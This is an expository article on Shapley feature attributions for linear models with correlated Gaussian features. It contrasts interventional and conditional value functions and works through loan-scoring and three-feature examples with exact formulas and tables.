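# Shapley attributions for linear models with correlated Gaussian features

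## The linear model, the Gaussian features and the Shapley value

A Shapley attribution divides one of a model's predictions among its features, which are input variables such as income or age. Analysts use these attributions to explain single decisions, such as why a bank's model gave one applicant a low score. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in cooperative game theory for sharing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Machine learning researchers later applied the rule to models, treating features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. To use it this way, one must first specify what prediction to expect when only some of the features are known. Researchers do this in two ways, and the results can differ sharply when features are correlated.

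Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a model that uses income but not postcode. The two are correlated, because richer people tend to live in more expensive areas. The interventional method attributes none of an applicant's score to postcode, while the conditional method attributes part of it to postcode. Both methods are working as intended, but they fill in unknown features differently, so their results can differ when features are correlated. For most models, one can only estimate the size of this difference by simulation. For a linear model with jointly Gaussian features, both attributions have exact formulas, so one can calculate the difference by hand for two features or with a short program for more.

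### The model and its features

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results:

f(x) = β0 + β1x1 + β2x2 + … + βnxn

Here β0 is a constant, βi is the coefficient of feature i, and x is the list of feature values for the case being explained. Capital X is a case drawn at random from the population. In the loan example, let x1 be income and x2 a numerical index of the postcode, such as the average house price there. The score could be f(x) = 50 + 10x1 + 0x2. The explanation includes postcode even though its coefficient is zero.

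The mean μi is the average of feature i over the population. The feature's variance is the average squared distance from that mean, and its square root is the standard deviation σi. The covariance of two features is the average of (Xi − μi)(Xj − μj), which is positive when above-average values of one tend to come with above-average values of the other. The covariance matrix Σ is an n-by-n table with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. (The similar-looking ∑ denotes a sum.) Dividing a covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation ρ, which lies between −1 and 1.

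Standardising the features, by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, makes hand calculations much shorter. Every feature then has mean 0 and variance 1, and for two features the only free parameter in Σ is the correlation ρ.

Features are jointly Gaussian when every weighted sum of them follows a normal distribution. This requires more than each feature being normal on its own. Suppose X1 is standard normal and a fair coin toss decides whether X2 equals X1 or −X1. Both features are normal and their correlation is zero, but they are dependent because they always have the same absolute value. Their sum is exactly zero half of the time, so it is not normal, and the features are not jointly Gaussian. When features are jointly Gaussian, μ and Σ determine the whole distribution, and uncorrelated features are independent. We also assume that no feature is an exact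 linear combination of the others, since otherwise some of the matrix inverses below do not exist.

### Predicting unknown features from known ones

Split the features into a coalition S, whose values are known, and the remaining features U. For jointly Gaussian features the expected values of the unknown ones are

E[X_U | X_S = x_S] = μ_U + Σ_US Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The bracket contains each known feature's deviation from its mean. Σ_SS is the covariance matrix of the known features, and its inverse corrects for overlap, so that two known features carrying nearly the same information are not counted twice. Σ_US contains the covariances between unknown and known features and converts the corrected deviations into expected shifts in the unknown features. The product Σ_US Σ_SS⁻¹ gives the coefficients from a regression of the unknown features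 on the known ones.

With two standardised features the means are 0, Σ_SS is 1 and Σ_US is ρ, which leaves

E[X2 | X1 = x1] = ρx1

If the correlation between income and the postcode index is 0.6, and an applicant's income is 2 standard deviations above average, the expected postcode index is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 standard deviations above average. The same rule predicts income from the postcode index, because it describes association, regardless of which feature causes the other. In the original units, the expected postcode index is μ2 + ρ(σ2/σ1)(x1 − μ1).

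Even when income is known, the postcode still varies around its expected value of 1.2. Its variance is 1 − ρ² = 0.64, whatever the income. This variance is irrelevant for a linear model, for a reason explained below.

### The Shapley value

One consultant earns 10 working alone, another earns 20 alone, and together they earn 40. The Shapley value splits the 40 by averaging what each consultant adds over the two orders in which they can join. If the first consultant starts, the first adds 10 and the second adds 30. If the second starts, each adds 20. The first consultant therefore receives 15 and the second receives 25.

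The general rule needs a value function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S. In the setting of predictions, v(S) is the prediction expected when only the features in S are known. The marginal contribution of feature i to S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in v when i joins. The Shapley value φi is the average of this quantity over all n! orderings of the features:

φi = (1/n!) ∑ [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)], summed over all orderings R

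where S_R is the set of features that come before i in ordering R. Many orderings put the same features ahead of i, so most papers group them and sum over coalitions instead:

φi = ∑ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all S without i

The weight is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S precede i. Those members can be ordered in |S|! ways, and the features after i can be ordered in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. With two features, both weights are 1/2. With three, feature 1 comes first in two of the six orderings, last in two, after only feature 2 in one, and after only feature 3 in one, so the weights are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

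Shapley derived this average from properties that a fair division ought to have, and proved that it is the only rule that has them all. For predictions, the properties are as follows.

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them receive equal attributions.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
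- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Some texts count three axioms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value*, for example, includes the null player axiom in a broader efficiency axiom. If a coalition T satisfies v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every coalition S, the shares of T's members must sum to v(T). Adding a null player to T gives a larger coalition that satisfies the same condition and has the same value, so the null player's share must be zero.

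All four axioms depend on the model f only through v. In the loan example, postcode has a coefficient of zero in f, but it is a null player only if learning the postcode never changes the *expected* score. Many papers call the null player a "dummy player", which is easy to confuse with the Dummy axiom, a separate requirement about the output of f.

### Two value functions and their many names

The conditional value function averages the model's output over the unknown features as they are distributed among cases that share the known values:

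v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The interventional value function holds the known features at their values and draws the unknown ones from their overall distribution, as if the known values carried no information about them:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_U)]

Both value functions equal the average prediction when no features are known and f(x) when all are known. The attributions therefore add up to the same total under either definition and can differ only in how they divide it. If the features are independent, knowing some of them gives no information about the rest, so the two value functions are identical. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes independence as the only case in which they coincide. This is right as a general rule, but when features are correlated, the attributions for a particular applicant can still agree by chance.

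Researchers were already averaging over the overall distribution before 2017, for instance in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's Shapley sampling values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), now the standard framework for this kind of attribution, and defined SHAP values by the conditional expectation. Because this expectation is hard to compute, Lundberg and Lee then assumed independent features, as the earlier methods had, and averaged over the overall distribution instead, which gives the interventional value function. For linear models, this approximation leads to a one-line formula that Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already noted.

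Two papers in 2019 drew opposite conclusions from this. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, kept the conditional definition as the target and treated the independence assumption as a source of error. They proposed several ways to estimate the conditional distribution, starting with the Gaussian formula above. In one experiment they fitted a linear model to three equally correlated Gaussian features. Lundberg and Lee's original algorithm did well at zero correlation, but every alternative was more accurate once the correlation passed 0.05. They measured accuracy against the exact conditional attributions, so the result shows how quickly the two kinds of attribution diverge, but not which kind an analyst should use.

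Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the shortcut was right and the definition wrong. They distinguished a person's real attributes from the numbers somebody types into the algorithm. If somebody sets the inputs in S by hand, the other inputs keep their overall distribution, including any correlations among themselves. In Judea Pearl's notation, where do(·) marks such an intervention, E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] therefore equals E[f(x_S, X_U)], which explains the word "interventional". The argument assumes only that the inputs determine the output, so it requires no theory of how income and postcode influence each other in the world.

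A year later, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application. They compared the options using linear models with Gaussian features, and much of what follows builds on that setup.

Papers use different names for the conditional and interventional versions. Chen and colleagues call the conditional version "observational", as does *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). Janzing and colleagues call the average behind the interventional version a "marginal expectation", and the result is commonly called "marginal Shapley values". This use of "marginal" is unrelated to "marginal contribution", which occurs in both versions. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) uses "on-manifold" for conditional and "off-manifold" for interventional. The manifold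 is the region where real data lie, and mixing one person's income with a stranger's postcode can produce a combination outside it.

The terms "SHAP value" and "intervention" can mislead because papers use them differently. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) defines the SHAP value with the interventional value function, which it describes as the most common one. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) defines it with the conditional one. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also conditions by intervention, but on the features in the world, so changing one feature may change others downstream. The resulting values depend on a causal diagram. In the paper's linear examples with two features, they match the marginal attributions when a hidden common cause produces the correlation, and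 the conditional ones when the features influence each other in a cycle. Checking the formula for v(S) is therefore safer than relying on the label.

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight Shapley variants for explainable AI (XAI) that differ in how they fill in absent features. Their "marginal" variant draws the absent features together, as they occur in the data, while "joint-marginal" draws each one separately. The two give the same attributions for a linear model.

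### Why the means are enough

Averages pass straight through a linear function: the average of f(X) is f applied to the average of X. Write mj for the expected value of an unknown feature j. Under either definition,

v(S) = β0 + ∑ βixi (over the known features) + ∑ βjmj (over the unknown ones)

The interventional value function sets mj to the plain mean μj, and the conditional one computes mj from the Gaussian formula. Because the model is linear, no other property of the distribution affects either value function. The leftover variance of 0.64 therefore has no effect, and it makes no difference whether absent features are drawn together or separately. The covariance matrix affects only the conditional version. For nonlinear models, the means are generally not enough. If f(x) = x1² and x1 is standardised, the mean of x1 is 0 and f(0) = 0, but the mean of x1² is 1.

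Avoiding simulation saves a lot of computation. In their experiments, Aas and colleagues used 1,000 samples for each combination of features and each prediction. Ten features form 1,024 coalitions, so explaining one prediction takes about a million evaluations of the model. In an appendix on linear models, they point out that analytical conditional means make the simulation unnecessary, and Biccari and colleagues work this out as an exact matrix formula. The same approach works for logistic regression, which banks often use for default risk, provided one explains the log odds rather than the probability, because only the log odds are linear in the features.

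For example, an applicant's income, x1, is 2 standard deviations above average and their postcode index is 1 above, with ρ = 0.6 and the score 50 + 10x1. Both value functions return 50 when neither feature is known and 70 when income is known, with or without the postcode. They differ when only the postcode is known. The interventional value function sets income to its mean and returns 50, while the conditional one uses the expected income given the postcode, 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and returns 56. When postcode comes first in the ordering, it therefore adds 6 points and income adds 14 under the conditional value function, compared with 0 and 20 under the interventional one.

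## Computing both attributions for two features

Suppose a second bank's model uses both income and postcode: f(x) = 2x1 + x2, where x1 is income and x2 is the postcode index, both standardised. The constant β0 is zero, so the average score is zero. The correlation is again 0.6. An applicant's income is 1 standard deviation above average and their postcode index is 2 standard deviations above, so x = (1, 2) and the score is 4. The interventional method assigns 2 points to each feature, while the conditional method assigns 1.1 to income and 2.9 to postcode.

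### The interventional formula

Under the interventional value function, each known feature contributes βixi to v(S) and each unknown feature contributes βjμj. When feature i joins a coalition, its own term changes from βiμi to βixi. All the other terms stay the same, because the unknown features keep their plain means no matter which features are known. For every coalition S without i, therefore,

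v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = βi(xi − μi)

The Shapley value is a weighted average of these marginal contributions, and the weights add up to 1. Since the contributions are all equal, the average is trivial:

φi = βi(xi − μi)

For the applicant above, income adds 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 points and postcode adds 1 × (2 − 0) = 2 points, in either order.

This proof works for any number of features. It uses their means but not their covariances, and it doesn't need the Gaussian assumption, so the features can be skewed, binary or strongly dependent. Many published versions nevertheless assume independence. Aas and colleagues proved the formula for independent features because they started from the conditional value function, which uses plain means only in special cases such as independence. Biccari and colleagues did the same for independent Gaussian features. The interventional value function leads to the same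 formula, as Chen and colleagues point out, and it does so even when the features are correlated.

The attribution βi(xi − μi) is also how much the prediction would fall if input i were reset to its mean and the other inputs were left alone. For a linear model, averaging over the whole population therefore gives the same attributions as comparing the applicant with one reference case whose features are all at their means. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends this reference case for linear models and shows a problem with the common alternative of setting every feature to zero. In its example, a man's gender receives an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1, although the two models make identical predictions. Measuring from the mean avoids this problem because swapping the codes reverses the sign of both the coefficient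 and the deviation from the mean, so their product stays the same.

A feature whose value is zero can also have a large attribution. The SHAP tutorial *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression* explains a model that classifies film reviews by their words. A word missing from a review has the value 0, but its mean μi is positive because other reviews contain it, so its attribution is −βiμi. In the tutorial, the absence of "bad" is often as important as the words that are present.

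### Log odds and probabilities

For logistic regression, the formula applies to the log odds, which the model converts to a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)). If 2x1 + x2 is the log odds that the applicant will repay a loan, income and postcode each add 2, and each addition multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4.

The formula fails for the probability. With Gaussian features, the average probability in this model is 0.5 and the applicant's is 0.982. The interventional value function gives 0.845 when only income is known and 0.775 when only postcode is known. Income therefore adds 0.345 if it comes first and 0.207 if it comes second. Averaged over both orders, the attributions are about 0.276 for income and 0.206 for postcode, even though the two features contribute equally to the log odds. They differ because an unknown feature with a large coefficient spreads out the log odds more,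 which pulls the average probability towards 0.5. Unlike the log-odds attributions, the probability attributions depend on the whole distribution of each feature.

SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* describes the log-odds scale as better for adding and subtracting, but says the choice of scale depends on the application. Aas and colleagues consider the choice more practical than mathematical, and see drawbacks in both scales. Adding up some of the attributions of a probability can give a number outside 0 to 1, and most people find contributions to the log odds hard to interpret.

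### The conditional formula

The conditional value function replaces an unknown feature with its expected value given the known one. For standardised features this is ρx1 for feature 2 and ρx2 for feature 1, so the four values are

v(∅) = β0

v(1) = β0 + β1x1 + β2ρx1

v(2) = β0 + β2x2 + β1ρx2

v(1,2) = β0 + β1x1 + β2x2

If feature 1 comes first, the marginal contributions are

- feature 1: v(1) − v(∅) = β1x1 + ρβ2x1
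- feature 2: v(1,2) − v(1) = β2(x2 − ρx1)

If feature 2 comes first, they are

- feature 2: v(2) − v(∅) = β2x2 + ρβ1x2
- feature 1: v(1,2) − v(2) = β1(x1 − ρx2)

Averaging each feature's two contributions gives

φ1 = β1x1 + (ρ/2)(β2x1 − β1x2)

φ2 = β2x2 + (ρ/2)(β1x2 − β2x1)

The first term in each line is the interventional attribution, and the second is the gap. The two gaps are equal and opposite, so the attributions still add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

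Given the applicant's income alone, the expected postcode index is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so v(1) = 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.6. Given the postcode index alone, the expected income is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so v(2) = 2 × 1.2 + 1 × 2 = 4.4. With both known, v(1,2) = 4.

| Ordering | Income adds | Postcode adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 2.6 | 1.4 | 4 |
| Postcode first | −0.4 | 4.4 | 4 |
| Average | 1.1 | 2.9 | 4 |

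The −0.4 arises because someone who already knows the postcode expects an income of 1.2, and the actual income is 1. Learning the actual income therefore lowers the expected score by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, even though that income is above average and its coefficient is positive.

The derivation requires each feature's conditional expectation given the other to be linear. Joint normality guarantees this, but specifying only the correlation does not. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) states the same formula for any two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, which is slightly too general. For example, let X1 be standard normal and let X2 = (X1² − 1)/√2. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0, so the formula predicts that the two attributions are equal. But X1 determines X2 (if X1 = 2, then X2 ≈ 2.12), so the attributions generally differ.

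### What each feature gains and loses

Rozenfeld finds the correlation terms "difficult to interpret". They become easier to understand if one writes them separately:

φ1 = β1x1 + ½ρβ2x1 − ½ρβ1x2

For the applicant's income, this is 2 + 0.3 − 1.2 = 1.1.

Income gains the 0.3 because it predicts the postcode. When income comes first, it raises the expected postcode index from 0 to 0.6, which adds 0.6 points to the expected score. Income receives credit for those points in only one of the two orderings, so averaging over both gives 0.3.

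Income loses 1.2 points because postcode predicts income. When postcode comes first, it raises the expected income from 0 to 1.2, which adds 2.4 points. Postcode gets credit for those points, and income gets credit only for the difference between its actual and expected values. This happens in one of the two orderings, so income loses half of the 2.4 points.

Whatever one feature gains, the other loses, and the net transfer is 0.9 points from income to postcode. Postcode gains more than it loses because the postcode index is further from average than income is, and because it predicts income, which has the larger coefficient.

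*Causal Shapley Values* divides the same terms into direct and indirect effects. A feature's direct effect comes from replacing its expected value with its actual one. Its indirect effect comes from the resulting change in the other features' expected values. Income's direct effect is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 and its indirect effect is 0.3. The 1.2 is subtracted from the direct effect because the postcode has already changed the expected income. Interventional attributions have no indirect effects.

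In this example, the interventional attributions are both 2, but the conditional ones differ. Researchers often describe conditional attributions as splitting credit between correlated features, which can suggest that correlation makes the attributions more equal. That description fits cases in which the standardised features have equal values. With x = (1, 1), for instance, the interventional attributions are (2, 1) and the conditional ones are (1.7, 1.3). Chen and colleagues observed this splitting in a simulation with three features, all set to 1. With x = (2, 1), both methods give (4, 1) because the gains and losses cancel.

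Correlated Gaussian features always help predict each other, but *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) considers data in which prediction may work in only one direction. Its method uses database rules to fill in unknown features. A person's age, for example, determines whether the database lists them as young, middle-aged or older, but the category does not determine the exact age. Suppose a linear model has two such features, with feature 1 determining feature 2, and the method fills in feature 1 from its overall distribution when only feature 2 is known. Half of feature 2's interventional attribution then moves to feature 1, and nothing moves back. Feature 1's attribution therefore includes the gain term without the loss term that accompanies it in the Gaussian formula.

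Rozenfeld argues that analysts should avoid the conditional attribution because it treats correlation as causation. Putting income first in the ordering corresponds to a world in which income influences postcode, putting postcode first corresponds to the reverse, and the conditional attribution averages the two. This is a good reason not to read conditional attributions as causal effects, but it does not make the value function wrong as a prediction. Among applicants whose income is 1 standard deviation above average, the average score is 2.6, whatever produces the correlation.

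### When the signs are surprising

The sign of an interventional attribution depends only on the feature's coefficient and on whether its value is above or below average. A conditional attribution can have a different sign, or be far from zero when the interventional one is zero.

Suppose a third bank gives postcode the larger coefficient, so β = (1, 2), and an applicant has a high income but lives in an average area, so x = (2, 0). The correlation is still 0.6. Given income alone, the expected postcode index is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so v(1) = 2 + 2 × 1.2 = 4.4. Given the postcode index alone, the expected income is average, so v(2) = 0. The actual score is 2.

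| Ordering | Income adds | Postcode adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 4.4 | −2.4 | 2 |
| Postcode first | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 3.2 | −1.2 | 2 |

The interventional attributions are 2 for income and 0 for the postcode index, because the index is exactly average. The conditional attributions are 3.2 and −1.2, which also sum to 2. The postcode attribution is negative because the applicant's index, although average for the population, is low for somebody with that income, and conditional attributions partly reflect that comparison.

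The applicant already lives in an average area, so resetting the postcode index to its mean would leave the score unchanged. They could easily misread the −1.2 as the points they would gain by moving to such an area.

A feature that is above average and has a positive coefficient can also receive a negative conditional attribution. If the second bank's applicant had an income of 0.4 instead of 1, with β still equal to (2, 1), the interventional attribution of income would be 0.8 and the conditional one would be 0.8 + 0.3 × (0.4 − 4) = −0.28. This income is above average but well below the 1.2 predicted from the postcode.

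*Causal Shapley Values* gives an example where such a comparison seems natural. A model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature, and the explanation also includes the season. The temperature is 13 degrees on two days, one in autumn and one in winter. The interventional attribution of temperature is the same on both days, although 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn. The conditional attribution of temperature differs between the two days.

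### Features with different means and variances

If the features are not standardised, one can use the slopes for predicting each feature from the other. An extra unit of feature 1 raises the expected value of feature 2 by ρσ2/σ1, and an extra unit of feature 2 raises the expected value of feature 1 by ρσ1/σ2. *Causal Shapley Values* derives the attributions with two separate slopes, and inserting these gives

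φ1 = β1(x1 − μ1) + (ρ/2)[β2(σ2/σ1)(x1 − μ1) − β1(σ1/σ2)(x2 − μ2)]

φ2 = β2(x2 − μ2) + (ρ/2)[β1(σ1/σ2)(x2 − μ2) − β2(σ2/σ1)(x1 − μ1)]

Standardising first is usually easier. Each value xi becomes (xi − μi)/σi, each coefficient is multiplied by σi, and the shorter formula then applies. The attributions need no conversion afterwards because they are in the units of the prediction.

Suppose income has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and the average house price in a postcode has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, all in thousands. The model is f(x) = −11 + 0.2x1 + 0.01x2, and the applicant has x = (50, 500). Standardising gives coefficients (2, 1) and values (1, 2), so this is the second bank's original example in different units. Each extra thousand of income raises the expected house price by 6 thousand, and each extra thousand of house price raises the expected income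 by 0.06 thousand. Income's attribution gains ½ × 0.01 × 6 × 10 = 0.3 and loses ½ × 0.2 × 0.06 × 200 = 1.2, as before.

A common mistake is to put the raw coefficients and deviations into the standardised formula. Here that gives −9.97 for income and 13.97 for postcode. These still add up to 4, so checking the total would not reveal the error. Another mistake is to invert one slope to get the other. The inverse of 6 is about 0.17, nearly three times the correct slope of 0.06, because both slopes include the factor ρ.

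### Comparison with a published table

The same formulas appear in the supplement to *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies models that predict how long colorectal cancer patients survive without a relapse. The smallest example in the supplement has a standard normal gene variable G and a disease variable D = γG + δ, where δ is independent normal noise with variance 1 − γ². Replacing G with x1, D with x2 and γ with ρ gives the formulas above.

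| Attribution | Notation used here | van de Wiel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, feature 1 | β1x1 | β1G |
| Interventional, feature 2 | β2x2 | β2D |
| Conditional, feature 1 | β1x1 + (ρ/2)(β2x1 − β1x2) | β1G + (γ/2)(β2G − β1D) |
| Conditional, feature 2 | β2x2 + (ρ/2)(β1x2 − β2x1) | β2D + (γ/2)(β1D − β2G) |

They call the interventional version "marginal" and the conditional version "symmetric". The second name distinguishes it from an "asymmetric" version that uses only the ordering with the gene first. They also say the marginal version assumes that the features are independent. This assumption is needed to approximate the conditional attributions with the marginal version, but not to compute the interventional attributions themselves.

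The noise variance matters when applying the table to other data. In the model, γ is the slope for predicting D from G, but the conditional formula also needs the slope for predicting G from D. Setting the noise variance to 1 − γ² gives D a variance of 1, which makes both slopes and the correlation equal to γ. If γ were 0.6 and the noise variance were 1 instead, D would have a variance of 1.36, the correlation would be about 0.51, and the slope for predicting G from D would be about 0.44, so one would need the formula for unequal variances.

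## Computing conditional attributions for three or more features

With three features, two known features can jointly predict the third, but one cannot add their separate predictions because the known features also predict each other. Suppose all correlations are 0.5 and the two known features both equal 1. Each alone predicts 0.5 for the third feature, but together they predict 0.667 rather than 1. The matrix inverse in the Gaussian formula makes this correction. The rest of the calculation is the same as for two features, but with more coalitions.

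### The procedure

For a linear model with n features:

1. List all 2ⁿ coalitions, from the empty one to the full set.
2. For each coalition S, compute the expected values of the unknown features, E[X_U | x_S] = μ_U + Σ_US Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S).
3. Put the known values and the expected values into the model. The result is v(S).
4. For each feature i and each coalition S without it, multiply v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) by |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!. The sum of these products is φi.

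Each v(S) is used in several marginal contributions, so a program should compute it once and store it. Broto, Bachoc and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity indices for independent groups of variables*, number the coalitions in binary for this purpose. Feature i counts as 2^(i−1), so the coalition {1, 3} is number 1 + 4 = 5. Adding feature i to a coalition S adds 2^(i−1) to its number, so the stored v(S ∪ {i}) is easy to find. Step 2 can use the R and Python package presented in *shapr* (2025), which includes the Gaussian formula and estimates μ and Σ with the sample mean and covariance matrix.

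Suppose f(x) = x1 + 2x2 + 3x3, the features are standardised with all correlations equal to 0.5, and an individual has x = (1, 1, 1). Chen and colleagues used this model and individual in a simulation, but the numbers are simple enough to calculate the attributions by hand.

If one feature is known, each of the other two has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If two are known, Σ_SS has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, so its inverse has 4/3 on the diagonal and −2/3 elsewhere. Multiplying Σ_US = (0.5, 0.5) by this inverse gives a regression coefficient of 0.5 × 4/3 − 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3 for each known feature. The expected value of the third is therefore 1/3 + 1/3 ≈ 0.667.

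| Known features | Expected value of each unknown feature | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 + 1 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 + 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.667 | 1 + 2 + 3 × 0.667 = 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.667 | 1 + 3 + 2 × 0.667 = 5.333 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.667 | 2 + 3 + 1 × 0.667 = 5.667 |
| All | – | 6 |

Each marginal contribution is the difference between two of these values. For example, feature 1 adds 5 − 4 = 1 if it joins after feature 2. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for joining first, 1/6 for joining after one particular feature, and 1/3 for joining last.

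| Feature | Joins first | Joins second | Joins last | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 1 after feature 2, 0.833 after feature 3 | 0.333 | 1.583 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 after feature 1, 1.167 after feature 3 | 0.667 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.833 after feature 1, 1.667 after feature 2 | 1 | 2.417 |

The conditional attributions add up to 6, as they should. The interventional attributions are (1, 2, 3), so at this correlation conditioning raises feature 1's attribution by 0.583 and lowers feature 3's by the same amount. Feature 2's attribution stays at 2 because its gains and losses cancel.

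### A slope times the unexpected part of a value

Feature 1 has a coefficient of 1 and a value of 1, yet its marginal contributions range from 0.333 to 3.5. One formula explains all of them:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = b(i|S) × (xi − E[Xi | xS])

where b(i|S) = Cov(Xi, f(X) | XS) / Var(Xi | XS)

Among individuals who share the known values xS, the average prediction is v(S) and the average of feature i is E[Xi | xS]. Feature i and the prediction are jointly Gaussian within this group, so learning xi changes the expected prediction by the group's regression slope of f(X) on Xi, multiplied by xi − E[Xi | xS]. The slope depends on which features are known but not on their values, because the conditional variances and covariances of Gaussian features are the same whatever the known values are.

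The slope has two parts. One is βi, the direct effect of feature i on the prediction. The other comes from the features that are still unknown, because a higher xi also changes what one expects of them:

b(i|S) = βi + ∑ βj × (slope for predicting Xj from Xi within the group), summed over the other unknown features j

Suppose feature 1 joins after feature 2. Among individuals with the same x2, the variance of X1 is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and its covariance with X3 is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. An extra unit of X1 therefore raises the expected value of X3 by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, and the slope is 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2. The other cases work the same way.

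| Already known | Slope b(1\|S) | Expected x1 | Unexpected part | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.667 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.833 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

In the interventional version, every row would have a slope of β1 = 1 and a deviation of x1 − μ1 = 1, so every contribution would be 1.

Both factors shrink in this table as more features become known, but neither has to. If features 2 and 3 were both −1, the expected value of feature 1 given both would be −0.667, and the unexpected part would be 1.667. The slope equals βi when feature i joins last, because no unknown features remain. If it joins earlier, the slope can have the opposite sign from βi. In a model f(x) = x1 − 3x2 with ρ = 0.5, the slope for feature 1 when it joins first is 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5. A high x1 raises the prediction directly, but it also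 raises the expected value of x2, which lowers the prediction by more.

This effect is omitted-variable bias. Regressing the model's predictions on feature i and the features in S, and leaving out the rest, gives feature i the coefficient b(i|S). Conditional attributions therefore average the coefficients from many smaller regressions, while the interventional attribution uses only the coefficient from the full model.

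A squared version of the formula appeared before most of the work on explaining single predictions. In *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016), Owen and Prieur divided the variance of a linear function among Gaussian features. Feature i's share is a weighted average of Cov(Xi, f(X) | XS)² / Var(Xi | XS), which is the variance of the marginal contribution above.

### The matrix form

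The procedure gives the attributions for one individual. Repeating it for thousands of individuals would waste a lot of computation, because the regression coefficients in step 2 are the same for everyone.

To separate the coefficients from the individual's values, Biccari and colleagues collect them in an n-by-n matrix for each coalition, Â_S. It converts an individual's deviations from the mean into expected deviations given the known features:

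E[X | xS] = μ + Â_S (x − μ)

In the row of a known feature, the matrix has a single 1, which returns the feature's actual value. In the row of an unknown feature, it has the regression coefficients Σ_US Σ_SS⁻¹. The columns of unknown features contain only zeros, so their values have no effect. Since the model is linear,

v(S) = β0 + βᵀμ + βᵀÂ_S (x − μ)

where βᵀ is the list of coefficients written as a row. When feature i joins, the first two terms cancel, and the marginal contribution is βᵀ(Â_{S∪{i}} − Â_S)(x − μ). Both βᵀ and (x − μ) are the same for every coalition, so one can take them outside the weighted average:

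φi = βᵀ Mi(Σ) (x − μ)

Mi(Σ) = ∑ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · (Â_{S∪{i}} − Â_S), summed over all S without i

Chen and colleagues had already derived an equivalent result with two matrices for each feature, one multiplying μ and the other multiplying x. In *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2023) showed that the first matrix is always the negative of the second, so a single matrix multiplying x − μ is enough.

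In the example with three features, M1 is as follows.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect through feature 1 | 1 | −0.194 | −0.194 |
| Effect through feature 2 | 0.222 | 0 | −0.028 |
| Effect through feature 3 | 0.222 | −0.028 | 0 |

The entry 1 in the top left corner is the direct effect, which is the same for any covariance matrix. The interventional version has this 1 and zeros everywhere else, so the other entries account for the difference between the two versions. The two entries of 0.222 give feature 1 credit for predicting features 2 and 3. The entries of −0.194 remove credit because features 2 and 3 also predict feature 1. The two small negative entries arise when feature 1 is added second. For instance, if x2 is already known, only the part of x1 that x2 does not predict can change the expected value of feature 3.

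Multiplying by β = (1, 2, 3) turns the matrix into a single row, and doing the same for M2 and M3 gives all three attributions:

φ1 = 2.111x1 − 0.278x2 − 0.250x3

φ2 = −0.472x1 + 2.889x2 − 0.417x3

φ3 = −0.639x1 − 0.611x2 + 3.667x3

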